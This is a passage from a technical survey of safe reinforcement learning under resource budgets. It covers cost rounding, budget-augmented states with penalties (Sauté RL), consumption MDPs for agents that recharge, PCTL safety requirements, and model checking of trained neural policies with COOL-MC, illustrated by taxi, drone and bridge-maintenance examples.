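If a small overshoot is acceptable, the designer can round the costs. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/*H*, so that over *H* steps the true total exceeds the budget by at most ε. For a battery of 8 units, 100 steps and an overshoot of 0.1, the multiples are 0.001 apart and there are at most about 8,000 possible totals. The resulting policy has at least as high a return as the best policy that stays within the budget. The calculation took about 2 seconds in tests on random knapsack problems with 100 steps and an allowed overshoot of 10%, but the budget was too large to exceed, so these tests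 measure only speed.

To avoid any overshoot, the designer can plan with a budget of *B* − ε. The agent then stays within the real budget but may lose a lot of return. For example, if the battery holds exactly 4 units, a margin of 0.1 rules out the short route. In McMahan and Zhu's tests with up to 50 steps, the loss was small.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids this loss for a single budget by rounding returns instead of costs. The algorithm calculates the smallest budget needed for each level of return, then picks the highest return that fits the agent's budget. In the two-route example, any return above −0.5 and up to 7 requires 4 units, so an agent with 8 units can achieve a return of 7. Rounding now affects only the return, and the policy never exceeds the budget. The method does not extend to two budgets, but it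 also finds nearly optimal deterministic policies for a limit on expected cost, a problem that had been open for nearly 25 years.

### What a penalty can do once the state records spending

Return to the task with two steps, and suppose the designer subtracts *K* points from any run that exceeds the budget of 8, instead of removing actions. The result depends on whether the state includes the first cost:

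| Penalty *K* | Agent without a record | Agent with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Overspends in half of all runs | Overspends in half of all runs |
| 10 to 20 | Overspends in half of all runs | Never overspends and earns 5 |
| Above 20 | Never overspends but earns 0 | Never overspends and earns 5 |

No penalty produces the behaviour the designer wants unless the agent has a record, in which case any penalty above 10 works. The agent can then respond to each of the two cases separately, so the penalty no longer has to balance them. The best policy also needs no randomness, which removes the main obstacle to using a fixed penalty for a limit on expected cost.

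*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), one of two learning methods that build on this idea, adds the remaining budget *z* to the state. While *z* is at least 0, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Once *z* is negative, the agent instead receives a penalty of *n* at every step. The method changes only the environment, so it works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Sootla and colleagues prove that if *n* is infinite and some policy can stay within the budget, the best policy never exceeds it. As *n* grows, the best attainable value approaches that of the infinite case.

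In practice *n* is finite, and how large it must be depends on the other rewards. Suppose the two-route agent has a budget of 8 and a simulated run continues after the budget is spent. On the long route, *z* is negative before the tenth move, so the agent loses *n* instead of receiving the 9.5 points for reaching the goal, and the route is worth −4.5 − *n*. With a failure penalty *F* of 25, the short route is worth 4.5, so the agent keeps to the budget even if *n* is 0. With *F* = 200, the short route is worth −13, and *n* must be above 8.5 for the agent to choose it.

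Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, record the cost so far and subtract λ times the total cost of any run that exceeds the budget. Let *V* be the best return without a budget and *V_B* the best return of a policy that never exceeds it. They prove three results:

- If λ is infinite, the optimal policy never exceeds the budget.
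- If λ is at least (*V* − *V_B*)/(α*B*), the policy exceeds the budget with probability at most α.
- If λ is at least (*V* − *V_B*)/φ, the expected cost is at most *B*. Here φ is *B* minus the largest contribution that runs within the budget can make to any policy's expected cost.

The second result follows from comparing returns. The optimal policy under the penalty earns at most *V* before penalties and at least *V_B* after them, so on average it loses at most *V* − *V_B* to penalties. Each run over the budget loses at least λ*B* to penalties, which limits how often such runs can happen.

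With *F* = 25 and a battery of 8, *V* is 5 and *V_B* is 4.5. To keep overspending to 5% of runs, the formula gives a λ of 1.25. But a λ just above 0.05 prevents overspending entirely, because the long route loses 10λ and is only half a point better than the short one before the penalty.

The second result also shows when a finite penalty can guarantee compliance in every run. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, one can choose α below the smallest nonzero probability with which any of them overspends. The optimal policy then never overspends, but the penalty may have to be very large. In the windy example with a battery of 7 and *F* = 0, the short route overspends in one run in 10,000, and λ must exceed 9,375 before the agent stops taking it. Removing the action also prevents overspending and needs no large penalty, but it requires knowing in advance how much of the resource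 the action could use.

### Experiments with recorded budgets

Sootla and colleagues compared their method with constrained policy optimisation and multiplier methods in several simulated control tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region and the budget is 10. During training, the costs per run were:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
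| Constrained policy optimisation | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Sauté RL | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Only Sauté RL kept the 99th percentile within the budget. Its task score was −61.35, slightly worse than the −60.85 without a constraint. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the multiplier methods, which aim to limit the average and had not converged in this task.

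In Point Goal, a navigation task with a budget of 20, the mean cost was 0.19 with Sauté RL and 19.2 with an ordinary multiplier. The 99th percentile for Sauté RL was 0, so at most 1% of its runs had any cost, and those runs averaged at least 19. Sootla and colleagues also found a few runs over the budget when they tested the trained policies. The guarantee for an infinite penalty therefore does not fully hold for a neural network trained with a finite one.

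Removing the remaining budget from the state while keeping the penalty made the agent overcautious in a double-pendulum task. It left much of its budget unused and performed worse. The removal did little harm in a single-pendulum task, where all test runs began in nearly the same position. Spending at any given moment was therefore similar across runs, and the agent had little need for a record of it.

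The size of the penalty, *n*, mattered less. With a budget of 40 in the double pendulum task, the 95th percentile of the cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7 for every *n* from 0 to 100,000. It stayed under the budget even at *n* = 0, probably because an agent that overspends stops earning reward. Performance was best at *n* = 1,000. At 10,000 and above, more runs went over the budget, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

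Because the budget is the starting value of *z*, one policy can work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably. A robot could therefore set off with a partly charged battery without being retrained.

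Jiang and colleagues tested their method on an 8 by 8 grid with 18 pits, similar to the one Satija and colleagues used. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and each pit adds a cost of between 1 and 1.5. The limit on expected cost is 2. Over five training runs, both versions of their method met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. The Lyapunov method earned more, but its cost was more than twice the limit. The method with backward value functions also exceeded the limit.

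In this grid, the agent performed well and stayed within its budget only when the method both recorded the cost and penalised overspending. Values of λ from 1 to 10 worked, while 0.001 had almost no effect. In a simulated motorway task, only a λ of 1 gave good results. In another task, one version of the method was too cautious, always meeting the limit but never reaching the goal.

These experiments report average costs, so they are weaker evidence for budgets on single runs. The training procedure also lowers λ by 5% whenever none of the recent runs reached the limit, and never raises it again. Lowering λ makes the agent less cautious. That suits a limit on the average, but a designer who needs every run to comply would have to keep the penalty high.

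### Recording violations for other kinds of limits

Two papers from 2026 use the same device for other limits. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* limits the probability that a run ever violates a constraint. It adds two yes-or-no entries to the state. One records whether the run has complied so far, and the other records whether the current state is the first violation. A run can have only one first violation, so the expected sum of the second entry is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A multiplier method can treat this sum as an ordinary expected cost. If a drone dips below its battery reserve three times in one flight, only the first dip counts.

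Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, address limits on long-run averages. Their state includes a total *z* that rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. An infinite penalty like the one in the theory of Sauté RL would make their analysis impossible, so they use a bounded one. At each step, the agent receives the extra reward

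Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where *z′* is the new total. The function Φ is 0 for totals up to 0, then curves upwards and finally rises in a straight line, so one step can never produce a very large penalty.

This has the same form as the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues deliberately leave the potential above 0 at the end when the agent has overspent. The agent therefore loses the value of Φ at its final total.

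With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the total violation both grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps would produce a total violation of about 1,000, or 0.001 per step. In simulations of 32,000 steps, the method had a smaller shortfall and less violation than an earlier multiplier method. The method suits a transmitter that must limit its average delay over months, but it would not stop a robot from draining its battery on the first day.

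## Agents that can recharge

An agent that can recharge can work indefinitely on a small battery, as long as it always reaches a charger in time. A running total of costs is a poor model of this because it allows the agent to store more energy than its battery can hold.

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, use a model that respects the size of the tank. A consumption MDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but no rewards. In their place it has:

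- a capacity, the largest amount of the resource that the agent can hold
- a consumption for each action in each state, which is a whole number and never negative
- a set of reload states, such as charging stations.

The resource level is the amount the agent has left. An action that uses *c* units lowers the level by *c*. An action taken in a reload state starts from a full battery, so the new level is the capacity minus *c*. An action that needs more than the agent has depletes the resource permanently. The agent may arrive at a reload state with exactly 0 units, because the refill takes effect when it leaves. The taxi with a fuel tank works much the same way, since leaving the gas station refills its tank.

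The proofs also assume that the agent cannot return to a state without using some of the resource. Most machines meet this condition, because even idling uses some power.

### Energy models

In the older energy models, each transition adds an integer to the resource level, negative for consumption and positive for charging. These models suit a rover that charges gradually from solar panels, while a consumption MDP suits a car that plugs in and waits until its battery is full.

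Assuming full refills makes planning easier. In 2020, Blahoudek and colleagues noted that no known planning method for energy models was guaranteed to run in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the model's description. Even deciding whether a player can keep its energy from falling below 0 against an opponent is at least as hard as solving a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token along the arrows of a graph. Each arrow carries a payoff, and one player tries to raise the long-run average payoff while the other tries to lower it. The same difficulty applies to MDPs, because an agent that must never run out of energy has to prepare for the worst outcome of every action, as if an opponent had chosen it.

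That obstacle has since been removed. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from October, includes algorithms for mean-payoff games that are only slightly slower than polynomial. In November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which chance decides some of the moves. This covers mean-payoff games, because *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (Zwick and Paterson) shows how to convert them efficiently into simple stochastic games. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) proves that mean-payoff games with chance moves are also no harder than simple stochastic games. A fast method for energy MDPs also requires a way to convert energy models into such games. Consumption MDPs can be solved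 without any of these results, using algorithms short enough to follow by hand.

### Never running out

The minimum safe level of a state is the smallest resource level from which some policy never runs out, whatever the random outcomes. The algorithm first calculates how much the agent needs to be certain of reaching a reload state in one or more moves. It starts with infinity for every state and repeats the update

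v(s) = minₐ [consumption(s,a) + max v(s′)]

until nothing changes. The maximum covers every next state *s′* that is possible after action *a*, and reload states count as 0 there. This resembles the Bellman equation, but with the worst next state in place of the average.

If the value of a reload state exceeds the battery's capacity, an agent that leaves it fully charged is not guaranteed to reach another refill. The algorithm removes that state from the set of reload states and recalculates all the values, because other reload states may have depended on it. In an example from *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021), removing one of four reload states makes two more unusable.

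When no more chargers need to be removed, the remaining ones have a minimum safe level of 0. For every other state, the level is v(s), or infinity if v(s) exceeds the capacity. An agent that starts with enough charge can stay safe by taking a fixed action in each state, without checking its battery level. However, it may travel back and forth between two chargers forever.

### Reaching a target as well

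The second problem is to never run out and to have some chance of reaching a target. For this, one outcome of an action has to lead on towards the target, and the agent has to survive all the others. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and hopes to arrive in state *t*, it needs

consumption(s,a) + max(x(t), highest minimum safe level among the other outcomes).

Here x(t) is the level needed to continue from *t* to the target. The algorithm picks the action and the hoped-for outcome that minimize this sum. At the start, x equals the minimum safe level in the target states and infinity everywhere else. After each round, the algorithm replaces values above the capacity with infinity and sets the remaining values of reload states to 0.

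The third problem is to reach the target with probability 1. The algorithm removes every charger from which the agent cannot reach the target, then solves the second problem again. It repeats these steps until the agent can reach the target from every remaining charger. An agent that never runs out of the resource must keep returning to these chargers, and on each visit it has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the target later. The probability that it never reaches the target is therefore 0. The same argument applies after each success, so the agent reaches the target again and again, as a patrol robot should.

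Even if the agent has to visit the target only once, it must not run out of energy afterwards. Suppose a drone uses one unit of energy per move and must photograph a site 7 moves from its only charger. With 7 units it could take the picture but not fly home. The algorithm prevents this by adding a final state after the target, which the agent can enter only by using the target's minimum safe level of energy, here 7 units. The drone therefore needs 14 units to set off.

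### A five-state example

Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has a battery capacity of 20 units and five states, called here the charger, the junction, the target and two detour states. The charger and the target both refill the battery. The agent has a choice only at the junction, where it can return to the charger using 2 units or try to reach the target using 5. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. If it fails, the agent lands in the first detour state, uses 1 unit to move to the second, and then uses 2 units to return to the junction.

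An agent that always returns to the charger is safe but never reaches the target. One that always tries for the target cannot be safe at any starting level, because a long enough series of failures drains its battery. The agent therefore has to take its resource level into account:

| State | Level needed to never run out | Level needed for a chance at the target, after one round | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
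| Charger | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Junction | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| First detour state | 5 | Infinite | 5 |
| Second detour state | 4 | Infinite | 4 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 10 is the sum of 5 units for the attempt and the 5 units the agent needs to survive in the first detour state. In the next round, the charger's value becomes 0, because an agent leaving the charger reaches the junction with 19 units, which is enough for an attempt. One round later, the junction's value falls to 2, because an agent with little charge can recharge before making an attempt. Under the resulting policy, the agent tries to reach the target if it has at least 10 units and otherwise turns back.

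After a full charge, the agent can make two attempts. If the first fails, the agent is back at the junction with 11 units. If the second fails too, the agent has 3 units left and returns to the charger with 1. The probability of failing every attempt over five charges is 1 in 1,024.

Unlike in the first problem, it now matters whether chance or an opponent determines the outcome of each attempt. An opponent could send the agent on the detour every time, so no policy would guarantee reaching the target.

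### A charger in the two-route example

Suppose the battery in the two-route example holds 8 units and the goal also refills it. A charger lies 6 moves from the start and 6 from the goal, on a path without holes. The long route of 10 moves is beyond the battery's range, but the agent can take a 12-move route through the charger instead. If we ignore the holes, the starting level decides which routes are possible:

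| Level at the start | Short route | Route through the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No | No |
| 4 or 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 8 | Yes | Yes |

The update for the first problem spreads outwards from the charger and the goal by one move per round, so the start receives its value of 4 in the fourth round. If the battery held 5 units, the algorithm would remove the charger, because the goal is 6 moves away from it.

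The three problems have different answers because of the holes. Suppose a fall ends the run without depleting the battery, so that each hole counts as a reload state that the agent cannot leave. The agent then needs only 1 unit to never run out, because it can move into the adjacent hole. It needs 4 units to have a chance of reaching the goal and 6 to reach it with probability 1. In the third problem, the algorithm removes both holes from the reload states because no path leads from them to the goal. This makes the last move of the short route unsafe, leaving only the route through the charger.

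An agent that maximises return may choose differently. At a move cost of 0.5, the route through the charger is worth 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4, and the short route is worth 7 − 0.1*F*, where *F* is the failure penalty. With 6 or more units, the agent would still risk the hole unless *F* exceeded 30.

### Intervals instead of a table

The policy for the five-state example depends on the resource level, but it does not need a separate entry for each of the 21 possible levels. At the junction, it needs only two thresholds, 2 and 10. The agent turns back at levels 2 to 9 and goes for the target at 10 or above. It keeps its current level in a counter and looks up the interval that contains it. The earlier taxi, which should drive to its passenger's destination with 9 units of fuel and refuel with 4, could use the same kind of rule.

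If the designer of the five-state example measured the battery in thousandths of a unit, the capacity would be 20,000 and a full table would have 20,001 entries per state. But the rule would still have two borders, at 2,000 and 10,000, and the counter would need 15 binary digits instead of 5.

The running time depends on the logarithm of the capacity for the same reason. With |S| states and |R| reload states, the algorithm for the second problem needs at most

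|R| + (|R| + 1)(|S| − |R| + 1)

rounds. This is 14 in the five-state example, at any capacity. Each round adds and compares numbers, and doubling the capacity makes those numbers only one binary digit longer. It also adds at most one border per state, so the number of intervals stays small. If the designer stored the level in the state instead, doubling the capacity would roughly double the number of states. For the taxi, moving the fuel level into a counter could divide the 8,576 states by up to 11, and a larger tank would add none.

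### Experiments in Manhattan, on Mars and under water

Blahoudek and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on an electric car in Manhattan, between 42nd and 116th Street. The states are street intersections, and those near real fast-charging stations are reload states. Energy consumption on each street varies with traffic. A consumption MDP does not allow this directly, so the model sends the car at random to one of three intermediate states, each with its own consumption for the rest of the block. The researchers estimated these values from data on travel times and electric cars' energy use.

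The model has 7,378 states and 8,473 actions. The car had to keep visiting a set of 100 randomly chosen target states without running out of charge. At a capacity of 95, an ordinary MDP that includes the battery level in its state has 527,475 states, about 71 times as many. Its running time kept growing with the capacity, while the new method's levelled off above 95. The researchers timed only the first stage of solving the ordinary MDP, so the comparison favours it.

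A second experiment tested the method's limits with a simulated Mars rover that has unlimited energy and a helicopter that can recharge only at the rover. The charging point therefore moves, and does not always move as planned. On an *n* by *n* grid, each vehicle can be in *n*² positions, so there are *n*⁴ states. With 160,000 states, the calculation took at most seven minutes on a desktop computer.

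The 2021 paper compares the method with Storm, an established program for analysing probabilistic models. The task was to steer an underwater vehicle through random ocean currents on grids of 10, 20 and 50 cells per side, with capacities from 1 to 10 times the side length. The new method was faster on all but the small problems. This is stronger evidence than the Manhattan comparison, because Storm is written in C++ for speed and the new method in Python.

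### Arriving eventually and arriving soon

A guarantee to reach the target with probability 1 does not limit how long the agent takes. Blahoudek and colleagues showed how much this matters on a 20 by 20 grid with one charger and one target. The underwater vehicle can make weak moves, which use little energy but may drift with the current, or strong moves, which use much more and always go where intended. The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times:

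| Policy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | More than 200 |
| Preference for likely outcomes | 51.27 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.3 | 19.53 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.5 | 15.00 |

With the standard algorithm, the vehicle did not reach the target within 200 steps in any run, although it is certain to get there eventually. The algorithm minimises the level that an action requires and ignores how likely the action is to succeed. In a small example from the paper, one action always leads to the target in 2 steps. Another requires the same level but has only a one in ten chance of success, so it takes 20 steps on average. The standard algorithm chooses between the two at random.

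The first improvement breaks such ties in favour of the action whose hoped-for outcome is more likely. It does not help if the unreliable action needs less energy, because then there is no tie. The second improvement therefore ignores every hoped-for outcome with a probability below a threshold. This alone could leave the agent without a policy at low energy levels, where it may have to rely on an unlikely outcome, so the algorithm then runs again without the threshold to choose actions for those levels. Suppose the reliable action in the small example needs 2 units and the unreliable one needs 1. With 2 units, the agent now takes the reliable action and arrives in 2 steps. With 1 unit, it has to take the unreliable action first, but it also reaches a charger if that action fails, and it arrives after 3.8 steps on average.

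Both improvements preserve the guarantees, but neither always finds the fastest policy. In one of the paper's examples, both lead to an average of 2⅔ steps when 2 would be possible. The designer also has to choose the threshold. In the underwater test, a threshold of 0.5 made the vehicle use strong moves almost exclusively, which worked well with that charger and battery but may not with others.

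### Known models, certain guarantees and no rewards

The method requires a model of the environment, though a less detailed one than linear programming does. The guarantees depend on which outcomes are possible and how much of the resource each action uses, but not on the exact probabilities, which only the two speed improvements use. The policy can still strand the agent if the designer overlooks a possible outcome or the battery has lost capacity with age.

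Consumption MDPs also rule out any route on which the agent could run out, however unlikely that is. In the windy version of the two-route example, where each move has a 0.1 chance of using 2 units, each half of the route through the charger can use 12 units, so the route is ruled out for an agent with a battery of 8. The short route is still allowed, although the agent falls into the hole in 10% of runs. On the route through the charger, it would run out in only about 3%. Many designers would prefer the risk of running out, but a consumption MDP doesn't let them choose it.

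Adding rewards would make the problem much harder. Finding the best policy for a single charge is already NP-hard, by McMahan and Zhu's knapsack argument. The algorithms in this section are fast because they only check whether the agent can survive and reach its target. A designer can still use rewards by letting the agent maximise reward among the safe actions (see "Blocking unsafe actions while the agent learns").

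Both papers list the same directions for future work: minimising expected consumption, games that include chance, and agents that can only partly observe their state. A robot of this last kind might know only that it is either 2 or 6 moves from its charger. In that case 4 units of charge may or may not be enough, and the robot can't decide whether to turn back just by knowing the minimum safe level for each state.

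## Stating safety requirements and checking trained policies

The algorithms for consumption MDPs can guarantee that an agent never runs out of fuel, but they cannot handle a requirement such as "run out of fuel in at most 1% of episodes". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language from the 1990s, can express such requirements. A program called a model checker can then use a model of the environment to compute whether a trained policy meets them.

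### Requirements about fuel

A PCTL requirement sets a limit on the probability that a run meets a given condition. The table shows four requirements for the taxi with a fuel tank. The symbol ◊ means "eventually", U means "until" and ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≤0.01(◊ *empty*) | The taxi runs out of fuel in at most 1% of runs |
| P≥0.99(◊ *both jobs done*) | The taxi completes both jobs in at least 99% of runs |
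| P≥0.9(◊≤40 *both jobs done*) | The taxi completes both jobs within 40 actions in at least 90% of runs |
| P≥0.99(¬*low fuel* U *both jobs done*) | In at least 99% of runs, the taxi completes both jobs and is never low on fuel before then |

A run meets an "until" condition only if it reaches the goal. In the two-route example, if the agent could stand still at the start and did so, it would never fall into the hole. It would therefore meet P≤0.05(◊ *hole*) but fail P≥0.95(¬*hole* U *goal*), because it would never reach the goal.

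Designers can also leave out the limit and ask for the probability itself, which Gross calls a PCTL query. The probability of eventually reaching the goal, P(◊ *goal*), is 0.9 on the short route, 1 on the long route and 0.95 for the agent that tosses a fair coin. With a step bound of 9 moves, the long route is too slow, so the probabilities become 0.9, 0 and 0.45.

A model checker can also compute the highest probability that any policy could attain. On the frozen lake, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, according to Gross, so no amount of training could produce a policy that meets a requirement of 0.9.

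The requirement P≤0.05(◊ *hole*) is the same constraint as in "Limits on expected cost". PCTL adds a precise way to define which runs count as failures, including failures that depend on the order of events.

### The fuel-reserve requirement

A taxi that runs out of fuel on the way to a pick-up inconveniences its driver, but one that runs out during a trip also strands a passenger. Gross therefore tests the taxi against a stricter requirement:

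P≥1(¬(*passenger* ∧ *fuel* < 4) U *jobs done* = 2)

The symbol ∧ means "and". With probability 1, the taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel.

This changes when the taxi has to refuel. Picking up a passenger uses a unit, so the taxi needs at least 5 units before the pick-up. With a passenger on board and exactly 4 units left, the taxi must either drop the passenger off or already be at the gas station, because any other action would leave it with 3 units and a passenger. Without a passenger, the taxi may still drive with 1 unit left.

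### Turning temporal requirements into rewards

Designers can also translate a temporal requirement into a reward and train an agent on it. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) does this for requirements written in linear temporal logic, which also has "eventually" and "until" but describes single runs and contains no probabilities. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks a run's progress towards meeting the requirement. The fuel-reserve requirement needs only three automaton states: in progress, fulfilled and violated. The agent learns on pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, and it earns a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state, here "fulfilled".

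If this reward is 1 and the agent receives it at most once, without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of meeting the requirement. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 in their experiments but state that the best policy under their reward still maximises that probability. The two-route example contradicts this. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that discounting makes a reward of 1 for reaching a target at step *k* worth γᵏ. The short route is therefore worth 0.9γ⁴ and the long, safe route γ¹⁰, so the agent prefers the safe route only if γ is above about 0.983.

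A larger discount factor solves the problem in this example, but the factor needed depends on the environment. If the chance of a fall were 0.001, γ would have to exceed about 0.9998. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues showing that no translation of a target-reaching objective into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

Average rewards avoid discounting but can require memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a single visit doesn't change the average over an infinite run, so a car that never visits the station gets the same average reward as one that visits once. A reward machine, which gives rewards based on its memory, can distinguish the two by recording whether the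 car has made no visits, one visit or more. The paper proves that such a machine exists for every requirement in linear temporal logic.

The details of the translation also matter. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2014 method that used a different type of automaton with a simple discounted reward. It also describes a later proof that this method does not guarantee an optimal policy.

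These results support Gross's view that some requirements have no equivalent reward, but only if rewards must be discounted or have no memory. An undiscounted reward of 1 for fulfilling the fuel-reserve requirement is equivalent to that requirement. But if the designer adds a penalty for each move to make the taxi faster, the agent can again trade safety for speed.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that if a requirement has no time limit, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of interactions, whatever reward it uses. Suppose one action leads to the goal and another to a trap, but each takes effect only with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. After *N* attempts, the agent has seen an effect with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in 100 million, a million attempts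 give the agent only a 1% chance of learning which action leads to the goal. An agent that does not know *p* cannot tell whether it has tried often enough.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a guarantee is possible when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement. This is true if the requirement has a step bound. It is also true if the agent has a battery that can't be recharged, because every run then ends after a known number of moves.

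For requirements without a time limit, Palasamudram and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. In stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it looks for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of error. In the two-route example, the smallest transition probability is 0.1, and the best deterministic policy is better than the next one by 0.1. From stage 4 on, 1/2ᵏ is below both values, so every stage without an error returns the long route. The errors eventually stop with probability 1, but an agent in an unknown environment cannot detect when they have stopped, so the designer still needs a way to check the learned policy.

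### A check by hand

Suppose an agent must cross a corridor of two cells to reach a goal. Each move takes it one cell forward with probability 0.8, leaves it in place with probability 0.1 and makes it fall with probability 0.1. The policy is to keep moving forward. Because the policy fixes the action in every state, only the states and transition probabilities remain, and they form the induced Markov chain.

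Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of reaching the goal from the first and second cells. Each is an average over what can happen on the next move:

x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.1x₁

x₂ = 0.8 + 0.1x₂

The solution is x₂ = 8/9 and x₁ = 64/81 ≈ 0.790. The agent falls in the remaining 21% of runs. A model checker solves the same kind of system, with one equation per state, for chains with thousands or millions of states.

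If each move uses one unit of fuel, the state must include the fuel level. The table gives the probability of reaching the goal for each combination:

| Fuel left | From the first cell | From the second cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 0.888 |

Each row follows from the one above. With 3 units in the first cell, for example, the probability is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.768. The agent runs out of fuel if it stalls three times (probability 0.001) or stalls twice and advances once (probability 0.024). It therefore runs out of fuel in 2.5% of runs and falls in 20.7%.

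With a fourth unit of fuel, the agent succeeds with probability 0.787 and runs out in 0.3% of runs. It would then meet the requirement P≥0.78(◊ *goal*), which it fails with 3 units. No tank size meets P≥0.8(◊ *goal*), because even unlimited fuel gives a success probability of only 0.790.

Requiring a reserve makes the task harder. If an agent that starts with 3 units must keep at least 2 until it reaches the goal, it has to succeed on both of its first two moves, which has probability 0.64.

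Simulation can only estimate these numbers. A designer would need about 24,000 runs to estimate the 2.5% chance of running out of the resource with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

### Checking a neural network with COOL-MC

A neural network does not come with a list of its actions, but one can feed it a state and observe which action it selects. COOL-MC, the tool of Gross and colleagues, uses this to build the induced Markov chain:

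1. It gives the start state to the network and records the selected action.
2. It looks up every state to which this action can lead and adds these states to the chain, with their probabilities.
3. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.
4. It passes the chain to the model checker Storm, which computes the probability in question.

COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and architecture do not matter. The policy must be memoryless, and the model must have discrete states and actions. If the network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and may not hold for a robot that handles unavailable actions differently.

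Gross and colleagues tested the tool in 2022 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the collision grid, the agent must avoid two moving obstacles.

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | Never runs out of fuel, always completes both jobs |
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | Falls with probability 0.18 |
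| Collision grid, 10 by 10 | 1.08 million | 1.00 million | 119 million | 29 million | 471 steps to a collision on average |
| Collision grid, 11 by 11 | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 212 million | 52 million | 546 steps to a collision on average |
| Collision grid, 12 by 12 | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 360 million | 89 million | Storm failed |

The taxi's chain is small because the taxi's moves are not random. Under a fixed policy, runs differ only in where new passengers appear, so the taxi never enters 97% of possible states. In the collision grid, the obstacles can turn up anywhere, whatever the agent does. The chain for the 10 by 10 grid has exactly 100³ states, one for each way to position the agent and the two obstacles. Fixing the policy removes about three quarters of the transitions but few of the states.

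With this saving, Storm could check the 10 by 10 grid, whose full MDP was too large for it. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than 4. On the 12 by 12 grid, COOL-MC could still build the chain, but Storm could not check it.

### Changing the tank or the budget

A model checker can also test a policy under conditions it was not trained for. Gross and colleagues placed two trained taxi policies in models with other tank sizes and recomputed the probabilities of running out of fuel and of completing both jobs. This check is useful before installing a policy in a different vehicle, because a smaller tank may not allow the detours the policy relies on, and a larger one produces fuel levels that did not occur in training.

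They also changed the policy's observations. In one test, the network received a reading of 6 whenever the tank held between 6 and 10 units, but the actual level in the tank was unchanged. In another, they assumed a sensor that cannot distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At any of these levels, the taxi may then take any action that the policy would choose at one of the three. Because this can leave several actions possible, the model checker computes best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single one.

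Gross applied the same kind of test to a budget in a March 2026 study of bridge maintenance. An agent manages three bridges for 20 years with a budget of 10 units that refills every four years. Each year it can do nothing to a bridge (0 units), carry out minor maintenance (1 unit) or major maintenance (2 units), or replace it (4 units). The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the Markov chains for the trained policy have at most about 28,000 states.

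The policy has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of using up its whole budget. Cutting the budget to 9 units raises the chance to about 1 in 500,000, and increasing the budget to 11 units lowers the chance to about 1 in 2.1 million. A designer who relied on simulation would probably see no such case in 100,000 runs, and so could not compare the three budgets.

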